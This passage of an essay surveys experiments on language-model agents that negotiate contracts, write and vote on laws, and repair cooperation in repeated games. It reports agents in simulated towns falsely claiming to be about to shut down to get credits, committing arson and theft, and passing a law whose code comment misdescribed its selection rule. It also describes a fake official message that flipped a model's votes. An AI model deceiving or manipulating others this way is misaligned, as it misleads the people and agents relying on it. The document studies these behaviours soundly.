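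The 80 boards differ in who needs help. On 20 of them, each agent can finish with its own chips. On another 20, each needs two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one of Red's chips. Six models played against copies of themselves: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models. Each was prompted to care only about its own score.

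In the main version of the game, agents could not swap chips. They could only promise to pay for one of the other agent's later moves. This exposes whoever performs first to what economists call the hold-up problem, because an agent that has already received what it needs has little reason to keep its side of the deal. On average, 32% of the promised payments failed when they came due, because the agent either refused or had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller Qwen model.

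Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate for up to eight turns before the first move. In one version, a separate language model turned the agreement into a structured record of who would pay for which squares. If both agents accepted the record, the software carried out the payments, and an agent that could not pay scored zero. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the separate model read the whole conversation before each move to decide whether the agreement covered that move.

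| Boards where each agent needs the other | Games in which both finished |
|---|---|
| No contract | 61% |
| Contract in ordinary language | 46% |
| Contract compiled to code | 79% |

The contracts in ordinary language failed, apparently because the agents treated a vague agreement as more complete than it was. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the agents needed four between them, so they still had to make further deals during play. With a contract in ordinary language, they proposed and accepted about half as many of these deals as with a compiled one. When they turned down a deal, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under compiled contracts. Bad judging was not the cause of the failure. Wyse and colleagues found only three errors among the 1,155 payments that the judge approved, although this count leaves out any payments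 it wrongly refused.

Each percentage is based on 20 boards, and five of the six models played each board only once. When GPT-4.1 repeated all its games, its finishing rate under ordinary-language contracts changed by 10 percentage points. There is stronger evidence that compiled contracts help. Across all boards, they raised the agents' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

Enforceable contracts helped less when agents could swap chips on the spot, raising joint scores only from 81% to 84%. An immediate swap leaves little room for cheating. Such contracts matter most when one agent has to perform before the other, which is common in business. For example, a firm that pays another firm's agent for a month of data processing can't inspect the work until the month is over.

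Enforced contracts can protect an agent against a partner that cheats, but they may do little for partners that already trust each other. In one set of games between different models, the smaller Qwen model moved first against GPT-4.1 on boards where each needed the other. Without a contract, Qwen kept 6% of its promises and averaged 51.5 points, while GPT-4.1 kept 79% and averaged only 3.2. With a compiled contract, Qwen averaged 65.2 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 48.5. When GPT-4.1 played Haiku 4.5, which kept every promise, compiled contracts lowered the pair's combined score from about 130 points to 120.

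### Unequal terms

On boards where only Blue needed help, the agents often accepted lopsided terms. This was clearest in a third version of the contract, under which each agent could promise the other up to 20 of its points for finishing. In 39% of these contracts, and 74% for the Qwen models, only one agent was promised any points. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red opened by demanding 20 points for a single red chip, and they settled on 18 points for Red and none for Blue.

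These terms were better for Blue than they look. If both agents take the shortest route of six moves, Red scores 70 without a deal and Blue scores nothing. With the deal, Red gives up a chip worth 5 points, receives 18 points in return and ends with 83, while Blue ends with 57. Blue gets most of the benefit, but only because Wyse and colleagues capped the payment at 20 points. Without the cap, Red could have demanded far more, and Blue would still have gained by accepting.

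Contracts over squares were more even. In 49% of them, each agent covered the same number of squares, although Red had the stronger position. These contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to Red's. Both agents did better than they could have done alone in only 6% of games with contracts over squares and 10% of games with contracts over points. An agent in Red's position that gains nothing has little reason to sign, and a firm that noticed this might tell its agent to refuse or bargain harder.

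The procedure also affected the terms. Red always spoke first and secured about 60% of the negotiated points even on boards where neither agent had an advantage. On boards that favoured Red, with GPT-4.1 agents, Red negotiated a net 12.9 points when the agents could see each other's chips and routes, compared with 5.1 when they couldn't. Whoever decides which agent speaks first and what each can see therefore influences who benefits, without writing any of the terms.

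### Who would enforce the terms

Enforceable commitments can also help larger groups. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) simulated a bank with 15 depositors that stays sound if enough of them leave their money in it. Across seven models, the bank failed in 77% of simulations. It failed in only 26% when depositors could form coalitions that locked their members' money in the bank until they gave notice. Among lenders to an indebted borrower, agreements that the borrower proposed, with no payment for joining, worked better than coalitions. Fewer agents committed early when they were paid to, and early commitments were what prevented a run.

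Some of this improvement may come from shared information rather than enforcement. Coalition members could see how much money the others had committed, while depositors in the baseline could not communicate. Fu and colleagues did not test a coalition whose members could share information but leave at will, so the effect of information alone is unknown.

In all three studies, the experimenters' software carried out what the agents had agreed.

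| Study | What the agents decided | What the experimenters supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | Payments, mediators' plans, votes and signatures | The voting rule, a complete record of moves, certain payment |
| Wyse and colleagues | Which squares or points to give each other | A judge, automatic transfers, a zero score for agents that could not pay |
| Fu and colleagues | Whether to commit, and in some versions what to offer | Locked funds and disclosures that no agent could falsify |

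The results are good evidence that language models can write and choose useful contract terms. But an outside system did the monitoring and sanctioning, so these arrangements are hybrids in the terms used so far, and the results are not evidence that agents can govern themselves by contract.

Enforcement would be harder outside an experiment. A program that runs a game has a record of every move, but a contract about the shared server might depend on facts that are harder to verify, such as whether a job was urgent or its results were usable. The payer must also have enough to cover what it owes. The prompts in CoopEval set no limit on payments, so an agent could promise more points than it would ever earn. In CT-Bench, the cap of 20 points prevented agents from owing more than they had. A smart contract could hold a deposit and pay it out automatically, but it would still need a reliable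 report of what happened on the server.

Agents could perhaps supply part of the enforcement, since the judge in CT-Bench was a language model and interpreted agreements accurately. But the experimenters chose it, it had no stake in the result, and it answered only simple questions about whether an agreement covered a particular square. Competing firms would have to agree on a judge, and each would have a reason to influence it.

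Many contracts also leave gaps. Hadfield and Koh point out that people fill these gaps by relying on shared norms and the value of a continuing relationship, and they ask how developers could build agents that do the same. Compiled contracts avoid arguments about meaning but can't cover events that nobody foresaw, so Wyse and colleagues expect them to work less well in volatile environments.

### Cheap bargaining and the rights it depends on

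If negotiating takes agents almost no time or money, they might settle many conflicts case by case, without a rule for each. This idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people can often bargain their way to an efficient outcome when one person's activity harms another.

Suppose a large job is worth 5 points to firm A but slows firm B's work on their shared server, which loses B 3 points. If A has the right to run the job, B would pay at most 3 points to prevent it, which is too little to persuade A. If B has the right to an undisturbed server, A can pay B 4 points for permission. The job runs in both cases, which is efficient because A gains more than B loses. The assignment of rights only determines who gains. But if negotiating costs 2.5 points, more than the 2 points a deal would create, the job doesn't run when B holds the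 right.

Agents that bargain at low cost could remove this obstacle. As Wyse and colleagues describe it, *The Coasean Singularity?*, a 2025 paper by Shahidi and co-authors, raises the possibility that agents will dramatically reduce transaction costs and make efficient, tailored agreements possible.

But low bargaining costs are not enough. In the example, B can sell permission only because everyone accepts that B has a right to an undisturbed server. If both firms claim that right, they first have to settle who pays whom, and each gains by being more stubborn than the other, as in the game of Chicken. A also needs to know that B won't take the 4 points and block the job anyway. Hadfield and Koh argue that voluntary trade requires property, contract and agency law, particularly when people trade through agents or across time.

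Agency law determines when a deal made by an agent binds its owner. Under ordinary rules, owners are liable only for what their agents had, or appeared to have, the authority to do. An owner who tells an agent only to make money may never have set limits on that authority. Another party could then negotiate a deal with the agent and find that the owner refuses to honour it.

Firms could also make their agents too stubborn to reach a deal. Hadfield and Koh note that bargaining through someone less desperate to agree is often an advantage, and that an owner has far more freedom to choose an AI agent's preferences than a human representative's. In the example, a deal creates 2 points. If each firm builds an agent that insists on at least 1.5 of them, the agents will never agree, however easy it is for them to negotiate.

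CT-Bench comes close to testing Coase's argument under ideal conditions. The agents owned their chips outright, negotiating did not lower their scores, and software carried out compiled contracts. On boards where each agent needed the other, at least one still failed to finish in 21% of games. The models date from 2025, and stronger ones may bargain better. But these failures occurred with property rights and enforcement already in place, and agents with different owners would usually have to establish both first.

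Enforcement doesn't have to come from a state. Hadfield and Koh mention that before the modern regulatory state, merchants kept records of one another's conduct and formed clubs that could exclude a cheat. Agents might do something similar by refusing to deal with any agent that breaks a contract, but exclusion works only if a cheat can't return under a new name. None of the three studies let agents try this kind of exclusion.

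## Agents that write and vote on their own laws

A contract binds only the agents that sign it, so one agent can block an agreement by refusing. A law passed by a majority also binds the agents that voted against it. If three firms share a server, two of their agents could adopt a schedule over the third's objection, but they could also use their majority to take the best hours for themselves or shut the third out altogether.

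### People who make their own rules

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that covenants without the sword are only words. On this view, people who agree to limit their use of a shared resource need an outside power to hold them to it. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested this in the laboratory. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly, but had no sanctions; some could sanction one another repeatedly but could not talk; and others talked once and could then sanction one another. Any sanctions came from the members rather than an outside authority.

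The study's subtitle, *Self-Governance Is Possible*, fits the figures from *AgentCity* given earlier, since groups in Ostrom's experiments that could both talk and sanction one another did far better than groups that could not talk.

The experimenters still decided which groups could talk and which could punish. Outside the laboratory, people often decide this themselves. An earlier version of the study, *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, describes fishers, irrigators and herders who organise themselves, monitor one another and punish those who break their commitments.

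### Laws written as code

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave language-model agents a similar problem and let them make their own laws. The simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, extends GovSim, an earlier game in which agents fish from a shared lake and must limit their catch to keep the fish from dying out.

Five agents fish for up to 12 rounds. After each round, the remaining fish double, up to the number the lake can hold:

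$$S_{t+1} = \min\left(C_{t+1},\; 2\max\left[0,\; S_t - H_t\right]\right)$$

Here $S_t$ is the number of fish at the start of round $t$, $H_t$ is the total catch and $C_t$ is the lake's capacity. If a full lake holds 100 fish, the agents can catch 50 every round, because the other 50 double back to 100. Each agent needs 7 fish per round. An agent that catches fewer draws on its savings and starves if they run out. The game has three versions, which differ only in what happens to the capacity.

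| Version | Lowest capacity | Sustainable catch at that capacity | Catch that five agents need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 35 |
| Tight supply | 65 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Shortage | 56 | 28 | 35 |

Under tight supply, the early surplus is just enough to cover the later gap if the agents don't waste it, but in the shortage it isn't enough. Once capacity has fallen to 56, five agents that catch 35 fish leave 21, which double to 42. The next catch leaves 7, which double to 14, enough for two agents. Four agents need only 28 fish a round, which the lake can supply indefinitely.

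Each round has five steps:

1. Each agent decides how many fish to catch.
2. The agents discuss the situation, and each may propose one law as a short Python program. A law can limit catches, set penalties, move resources between the agents and a common treasury, or remove a member.
3. The software runs the law on a copy of the game. If the law breaks a basic constraint, for instance by creating resources from nothing, the author has two chances to repair it.
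4. The agents see a one-sentence summary of each valid law and a list of its immediate effects, and then vote. A majority is enough.
5. The software runs every enacted law in each later round, until the agents repeal or amend it.

For comparison, Rehm ran games in which the agents could talk but not make laws. Eight models took part, two each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and the Qwen family. They included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini but none of the strongest current models. In each run, one model played all five agents. Each model played every condition five times, for 40 runs per condition.

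A run counted as a success if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved.

| Version | Success with talk only | Success with talk and laws |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight supply | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shortage | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement under abundance could be due to chance. Laws changed the result in 15 of the 40 matched pairs of runs, improving it in 12 and worsening it in 3. If better and worse results were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. But Rehm made six comparisons of this kind, which makes it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance. Correcting for this raises the figure to 21.1%.

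The effect of laws also varied widely between models. Without laws, Claude Haiku 4.5's agents emptied the lake within a few rounds and failed in every run, but with laws they succeeded in four runs out of five. Mistral Small 4 succeeded in three runs without laws and only one with them. Five runs per model are too few to say much about any single model, but the results suggest that law-making helps some agents and distracts others.

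### Laws that remove members

In the shortage, a group without savings from earlier rounds can avoid starvation only by becoming smaller. The agents often recognized this and drafted laws to shrink the group, but voted nearly all of them down. Across the three versions, they enacted 531 of all 2,171 valid proposals.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
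| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victim shown on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal under conditions not yet met | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Self-interest explains part of this. Suppose one agent must leave or all five will starve. An agent that cares only about its own survival should vote for a fair draw, which gives it a 4 in 5 chance of surviving instead of almost none. But once the draw has picked an agent, that agent has nothing to gain by voting yes. Nearly all the removal laws were general rules that named nobody in the code, but the test run applied the rule and put the names on the ballot, which amounts to holding the draw before the vote. In shortage games without extended reasoning, agents voted for removal laws they had written 66% of the time when the ballot named others, and 19% of the time when it named the agent that wrote the law.

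Majority voting makes the problem worse. If the agents a law would remove all vote against it, a law removing two of five agents needs the votes of all three others, and a law removing three cannot pass.

Agents that a law would have spared voted for it only 18% of the time, which self-interest doesn't explain, since they had the most to gain. Some of their caution may have been sensible. Removing one agent is enough if the group acts while the lake is still full, but 91 of the 118 laws that named victims in the shortage would have removed at least two at once. Only one of those 91 passed. It removed four of the five agents, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. The voters saw only a summary of the law. A comment in its code described the selection as a fair lottery, but the program ranked agents by how long they had been in the game.

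That run was the only success in the shortage. Rehm counts deliberate removal separately from starvation, so a lake with one remaining fisher qualifies as a success. Whether it should qualify depends on what happens to an agent that has to leave. For a firm that loses access to a shared server, removal might differ little from starvation.

### The same law, now or later

Laws that would remove someone only under future conditions passed more often than laws that would remove someone immediately. The laws differed in other ways too, so Rehm took one real law from a game and changed only its timing. The law limited catches when fish ran low and removed any agent that still couldn't meet its needs. In one version, it removed an agent immediately, and the ballot named the agent. In the other, it would remove an agent only if the stock fell to 10 fish, and the ballot listed no effects. The first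 version won 8.3% of votes and the second 54.7%.

A follow-up separated the timing from the name.

| | Victim not named | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Removal later | 55.0% | 33.0% |

The timing of a removal affected votes more than whether the victim was named. When the removal was set for later, naming the victim cut agents' support for their own removal from 53.8% to 15.3%, but their support for another agent's removal only from 56.1% to 50.6%. Votes also varied by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the law for immediate removal on all 60 ballots and accepted the law for later removal on all 60, while GPT-5.4 Nano rejected both almost every time.

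Two-thirds of those who voted on the later version mentioned the removal clause in their explanations, so most of them had noticed it. When voters saw the full code instead of a summary, 80% mentioned the clause, and support fell for both versions, but a gap between them remained. Rehm concludes that the form of a choice influences what agents legislate more than their ethical beliefs do.

That conclusion goes somewhat too far, because the two versions also differ in substance. A law that removes someone if the stock collapses may never remove anyone. Across all the games, agents enacted 31 laws that named a victim, and 28 of those runs went on to remove a member. They enacted 66 laws with no immediate victim, and only 24 of those runs went on to remove a member. Agreeing to a general rule before anyone knows whom it will affect is a reasonable way to share a risk, as people do when they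 buy insurance together.

But the delayed version of the law that agents were willing to pass would probably have taken effect too late to save anyone, because a lake with 10 fish can't support even one agent. If a lone survivor catches 7, the remaining 3 double to 6, and the agent starves in the next round unless it has savings.

Votes also depended on how the agents had been told to think of themselves. On another fixed ballot, which proposed removing one agent during the shortage, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. The duty note also praised removal and promised that sacrifice would be rewarded, so Rehm treats its effect as an upper limit. Support for removing others fell by 28 percentage points when a note required a documented violation and a prior warning, and by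 10 when a note warned that the removed agent would not survive.

If the agents had different owners, each owner would write its own agent's instructions. A firm has little reason to tell its agent to sacrifice itself, so the 2.5% may be the more realistic figure. Outsiders could also interfere with the votes. Rehm searched for a message that would change how one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, voted when fish were plentiful. A fake official correction claiming that there was a shortage and that the victim had consented raised approval from 3 of 40 ballots to 37.

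### A treasury, more reasoning or a single ruler

Rehm tried three changes to the shortage game. The first started the treasury with 100 units, which the agents could distribute only by passing a law. At the lowest capacity, five agents fall 7 fish short each round, so 100 units cover the gap for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasts. The second let the models reason at length before proposing and voting. The third gave one agent the power to enact laws without a vote.

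| Shortage game | Successful runs out of 40 | Average survivors out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laws | 1 | 0.45 |
| Full treasury | 11 | 1.40 |
| Extended reasoning | 11 | 0.82 |
| Single ruler | 6 | 0.47 |

Eleven groups succeeded with a treasury and eleven with extended reasoning. Ten of the successful treasury groups kept all five members, while all of the successful reasoning groups removed some. Agents with extended reasoning proposed more removals and passed more of them. GPT-5.4 Nano proposed none without extended reasoning, but with it proposed 39 and passed 29.

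Most groups failed even with enough in the treasury to feed everyone, and five of the eight models never succeeded. Part of the difficulty was writing laws that worked. One group enacted a welfare law that added money to poor agents' accounts but did not deduct it from the treasury. The law passed its test because no agent was poor at the time, but the software cancelled the payment whenever one was needed.

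Rehm argues that agents fail in the shortage because they draft the necessary laws but won't pass them. The results with a single ruler only partly support this. The ruler could enact any removal, but succeeded in only 6 runs, not significantly more than under voting. Three of the eight models never proposed a removal as ruler, so the vote wasn't the obstacle for them. Rulers also enacted slightly fewer laws per run than voting groups.

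### Five simulated towns

The fishery has one resource, and its software enforces every law. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran ten agents for 15 days in a town with more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging takes credits, which agents earn by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also steal credits, punch one another and set buildings on fire, although their instructions describe these acts as crimes.

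Any agent can propose a law at the town hall. It passes when 70% of all agents support it, and the proposer counts as a supporter. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth used all four models.

| Town | Alive at the end | Constitutional articles added | Votes in favour | Crimes per 100 actions | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 | 98% | 0 | 18 |
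| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 | 55–85% | 5.3 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 | High, but few votes | 4.6 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | No votes | 0.4 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 15 | Near 55% | 0.04–4.2, depending on the model | 12 |

Staying alive depended on earning credits and remembering to recharge, so these results don't show that good government kept agents alive. The Gemini town had the highest crime rate but lost no agents. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes, never voted on the proposals before them, and all died.

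Writing laws did not stop crime either. In the mixed town, two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 recorded crimes. Flora burned 3 buildings on day 4 and 12 on day 12, while the town kept adding articles to its constitution. On day 10, after Flora had twice burned down the home of Kade, a Claude agent, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only offences in more than 4,000 actions. The threat and thefts look like the kind of peer punishment that supports reciprocity, but the town's rules made them crimes, and the fires continued.

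The number of crimes in the mixed town later levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but seven of the ten died during the run, which could explain the levelling off equally well. They also found that agents running on Grok committed crimes in 0.4% of their actions in the mixed town, compared with 4.6% in their own town. Calmer neighbours may have restrained them, but the comparison is between three agents in one run and ten in another, and the three had only some of the ten roles.

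Attempts to corrupt the voting mostly failed. Agents in the Grok town offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five towns, the records show only two confirmed exchanges of this kind, and in one the recipient returned the money.

### Near-unanimous votes in the Claude town

The Claude town looks like the best case for self-government, but its agents rarely voted against a proposal. They passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. Over the 15-day run they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour, even though the instructions told agents not to simply vote for everything. Akkil and colleagues classify any approval rate above 85% as rubber-stamping.

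The voting procedure probably exaggerates the agreement. A proposal passed automatically once six agents had joined the proposer, and proposals received 5.7 votes on average. In a town of ten, three agents might never have voted on a given law, and their views on it are unknown. The agents were also copies of one model with different roles, and copies that reason alike tend to agree. Their approval is weak evidence of whether agents of rival firms would consent to the same laws. The mixed town, where about half the votes were in favour, is a better guide, although one company still ran every agent in it.

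The absence of crime is also weak evidence that the agents' own laws worked. The designers had banned violence, theft and arson before the first day, so the Claude agents were obeying the designers' rules. Akkil and colleagues counted the 32 articles the agents added but did not measure whether the agents followed them.

The agents were less careful about telling the truth. In all 18 verified deceptions, an agent falsely claimed to be short of credits, typically by telling others that it was about to shut down. Akkil and colleagues' classifier flagged 29 cases in this town, including these 18 and another 11 from declared experiments, but they came from only about six episodes because one false appeal to five agents counts as five deceptions.

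Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the broad outcome stayed the same, but all the detailed figures come from one run that they selected as representative. They work for Emergence AI, which built the platform, and they assigned the labels for the towns, such as "stability" and "collapse". Some of their numbers are also inconsistent. Flora committed 28 acts of arson according to one count and 56 according to another. They have released the prompts and logs, so others can check the results. They used cheaper versions of the models, and stronger ones might behave differently.

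### What the designers supplied

Agents made rules in both simulations, but they did not supply all four functions of governance in either.

| Function | Fishery | Towns |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules | Agents, within limits on what a law can change | Agents, starting from bans and a five-article constitution that the designers wrote |
| Monitoring | Software with a complete record of catches | Witnesses and complaints, plus a daily newspaper that a system agent wrote |
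| Sanctioning | Software, on terms that the agents passed | Retaliation by agents, and any penalties they passed at the town hall |
| Revising | Agents vote, software applies the change | Agents vote, a hidden administrator applies the change |

In the fishery, the software by default confiscated whatever an agent caught above its limit. No agent had to pay to punish another, so the game avoided the second-order problem that had troubled groups in the public goods game. The fishery provides good evidence about how agents make laws but hardly any about whether they can enforce them. It also provides little evidence about how agents revise laws, because Rehm classifies proposals by their content and doesn't separate amendments from new laws.

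The towns left more of the enforcement to the agents, and that was where they did worst. Another language model, invisible to the residents, acted as administrator. It reviewed every proposal and carried out those that passed, but it sometimes failed. When the mixed town approved the creation of a new agent called Lux, the administrator marked the proposal as implemented. The residents wrote a welcome protocol and a letter to Lux, but Lux never appeared.

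The designers also influenced the content of the laws. In Flora's role description, they instructed it to push for taxes, bounties and penalties, and wrote that the economy should punish inaction. On the first day in the Claude town, Flora proposed the tax on inactivity. The constitution made voting a duty and required proof for any claim of progress, a requirement that resembles the rule about testable research. The agents adopted and extended ideas that the designers had supplied.

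Procedures can matter as much as instructions. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) had the same models trade under five sets of market rules. Four buyers and four sellers could create at most 120 points of value per period. The agents realised 88.6% of that value when everyone submitted a sealed price and a central program matched them, and 56.4% when the program paired buyers and sellers at random to bargain. The rules also affected how the gains were split, with buyers receiving 83.7% when sellers posted the prices and 14.3% when buyers did.

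The agents in the fishery did not control its most important procedures. They could not change the majority rule or decide whether the ballot would reveal a law's victims before the vote. In the towns, the agents could in principle amend any article, including the one that set the 70% threshold. This threshold became harder to meet as agents died. If it applied to the living, the three survivors of the mixed town had to be unanimous even to change the threshold, since two out of three is only 67%.

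## How an emergent order repairs itself

Agents that make their own laws can vote to change a bad one. Defenders of spontaneous order claim that an order nobody designed can correct itself without a vote. According to the essay on Econlib, it does so as long as individuals are free to act on what they know, and outside interference usually makes things worse. Markets also need certain conditions to work at their best, according to the essay, including enforceable property rights and the rule of law. Agents with different owners may not have these conditions.

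Self-correction can mean repair, which returns a population to the equilibrium it had before an error or a breach, or improvement, which moves it to a better one. The essay points out that a heating system with a thermostat also corrects itself, although engineers designed it. The thermostat only repairs, because it returns a room to the set temperature even if that temperature is uncomfortable.

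### Recovering from a mistake

Suppose both agents in the repeated server game play tit-for-tat, and a software fault makes A defect once. In the next round, B copies A's defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. The two then swap roles every round, so each alternates between 3 points and 0, averaging 1.5 instead of 2. Another mistake can restore cooperation, but it is just as likely to leave both agents defecting. If both agents make random mistakes at the same rate, however low, they spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half alternating and a quarter in mutual defection, which also averages 1.5 points.

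Under grim trigger, one mistake ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-two-tats ignores an isolated mistake, but an agent can exploit this by defecting every other round, which earns the agent an average of 2.5 points per round and its partner 1.

Generous tit-for-tat uses chance to avoid both problems, as *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) explains. It always cooperates after its partner has cooperated, and forgives a defection with some probability $g$. To see how large $g$ can be, let $R$ be the reward for mutual cooperation, $T$ the temptation payoff for defecting alone, $S$ the payoff for cooperating alone and $P$ the payoff for mutual defection. In the server game, $T=3$, $R=2$, $P=1$ and $S=0$. Nowak and Sigmund's formula from 1992 gives

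$$g = \min\left\{1 - \frac{T-R}{R-S},\; \frac{R-P}{T-P}\right\} = \min\left\{\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}\right\} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The first term deters an agent from defecting once and then cooperating again. The agent gains 1 point immediately and loses 2 in the next round if its partner retaliates, so the probability of retaliation must be at least 1/2. The second term deters constant defection, which earns an average of $1 + 2g$ points per round and must not earn more than 2. At $g = 1/2$, a mistake leads to one further defection on average before cooperation resumes. The formula assumes a very long game. At $\delta = 0.8$, the game may end before the partner retaliates, so $g$ can be at most 0.375.

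Win-stay, lose-shift restores cooperation without relying on chance. An agent repeats its last move if it earned $T$ or $R$, and changes it if it earned $P$ or $S$. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes this as changing moves whenever the payoff falls below an aspiration level between $P$ and $R$. When A defects by mistake, A earns 3 points and defects again, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 point and switch to cooperation, two rounds after the mistake.

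The table shows how pairs of agents recover under three strategies, with A's move first, C for cooperation and D for defection.

| Strategy of both agents | A's mistake | One round later | Two rounds later | Three rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| Tit-for-tat that corrects its own errors | D, C | D, D | C, D | C, C |

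The quick recovery under win-stay, lose-shift also reduces the penalty for deliberate defection. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) gives the condition for stability as $2R > T + P$. The server game narrowly fails this condition because both sides equal 4. An agent that defects once gets 3 points and then 1, instead of 2 in each round. Because the gain comes first and the game may end before the loss, defecting once earns 10.2 points at $\delta = 0.8$, slightly more than the 10 from cooperating. If mutual cooperation gave 2.2 points instead of 2, defecting once would earn less than cooperating at any $\delta$ above 2/3.

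Constant defectors also do well against win-stay, lose-shift. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma on a Cycle* (2011) points out that the strategy keeps returning to cooperation and gets the lowest payoff in every other round. The defector alternately earns 3 points and 1 point, for a total of 10.56 at $\delta = 0.8$. But win-stay, lose-shift keeps out the unconditional cooperators that can undermine tit-for-tat. If it defects against an unconditional cooperator by mistake, it earns 3 points and keeps defecting, so the cooperator earns less than the rest of the population.

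The last strategy in the table, from *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat*, makes each agent responsible only for its own errors. The agent normally plays tit-for-tat, but once it recognises that it has defected by mistake, it plays the opposite of its partner's last move until cooperation returns. If the partner defects alone twice in a row, the agent goes back to tit-for-tat. An agent gains nothing by pretending to have made a mistake, because it gets 3, 1 and 0 points over three rounds instead of 2, 2 and 2. This approach could suit software agents, which can log both the move they intended and the move they made. It is harder to apply when an agent has misread its partner's move, because then neither agent has acted against its own intention.

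The right strategy also depends on whether agents move at the same time or take turns. When agents take turns, neither tit-for-tat nor win-stay, lose-shift recovers from errors, according to *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013). After one mistaken defection, two tit-for-tat agents keep defecting until one makes another mistake. A strategy called Forgiver recovers by defecting once in response to a defection and then offering to cooperate again. Agents that answer each other's messages are effectively taking turns, so a strategy that works well when agents move at the same time may fail for them.

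There is less evidence on how language models recover from mistakes. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fontana and co-authors in which earlier models were notably more forgiving than people in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Forgiveness should help with repair, but it may also invite exploitation. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Chacon-Chamorro and co-authors that followed groups from normal conditions through a disruption to recovery. Language-model agents coped better with social shocks, such as hostile newcomers, while agents trained by reinforcement learning coped better with shocks to resources.

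### What repair restores

Repair preserves bad orders as well as good ones. If two agents always defect and one cooperates by mistake, it gets 0 points and goes back to defecting. Retaliation can also restore the unfair arrangement in which A takes more than its half of the server in every third round, because B's departures from that arrangement count as breaches. Two agents that play win-stay, lose-shift escape from mutual defection because they treat 1 point as a loss, but they are returning to their usual pattern of cooperation, which a population of constant defectors doesn't have.

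Repair is also harder when mistakes use up a resource the agents share. In financial simulations by Fu and colleagues, the bank usually failed when depositors could not make commitments. Agents without commitments also failed in 83% of loan-renewal games, but in only 23% of crowdfunding games. An investor who hesitates to back a crowdfunding project can pledge in a later round, and the money is returned if the project fails. But a depositor who withdraws forces the bank to use its cash or sell assets at a discount, which gives the remaining depositors more reason to withdraw.

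Forgiveness, correcting one's own errors and the win-stay, lose-shift strategy repair an order but don't improve it. To improve an order without a central decision, agents need to see how an alternative performs and be free to leave for it. The population also needs enough variation for a better alternative to exist. A vote to amend a law can improve an order too, but it requires a majority, whereas one agent can leave without anyone's agreement.

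### Leaving for a better community

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach studied this kind of movement among people in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), which is also the first chapter of Gürerk's 2007 thesis, *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas*. Seven populations of 12 people played the public goods game described earlier for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, everyone chose to join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions. At the end of each round, everyone saw anonymous results from both groups.

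The group with sanctions looked like a poor choice at first, and only 37% of people joined it in the first round. They contributed an average of 12.7 of their 20 tokens, compared with 7.3 in the other group. But they lost so much through punishment that they earned less, 38.1 tokens compared with 44.4. Free riders in the group without sanctions earned the most, 49.7 tokens, and more people copied them in the second round. Contributions and free riders' earnings in that group then fell. From the fifth round, people who contributed heavily in the group with sanctions earned more than free riders in the other group.

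By the last round, 93% of people had chosen the group with sanctions, where they contributed an average of 19.4 tokens. Of those who switched to this group, 80% contributed more than in the previous round, and 27% went from contributing nothing to contributing everything. Most newcomers also started punishing immediately, although they would have earned more by leaving punishment to others. This second-order problem shrank as cooperation spread, because there were fewer free riders to punish. In the last ten rounds, high contributors who punished earned 98.7% as much as those who didn't.

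This was an improvement on a stable order, since nobody in the group without sanctions could have gained by contributing more alone. People escaped that equilibrium by leaving the group. They had a better group to join because a minority, at least 15.5% of participants, contributed heavily and punished free riders there from the time they joined, despite early losses.

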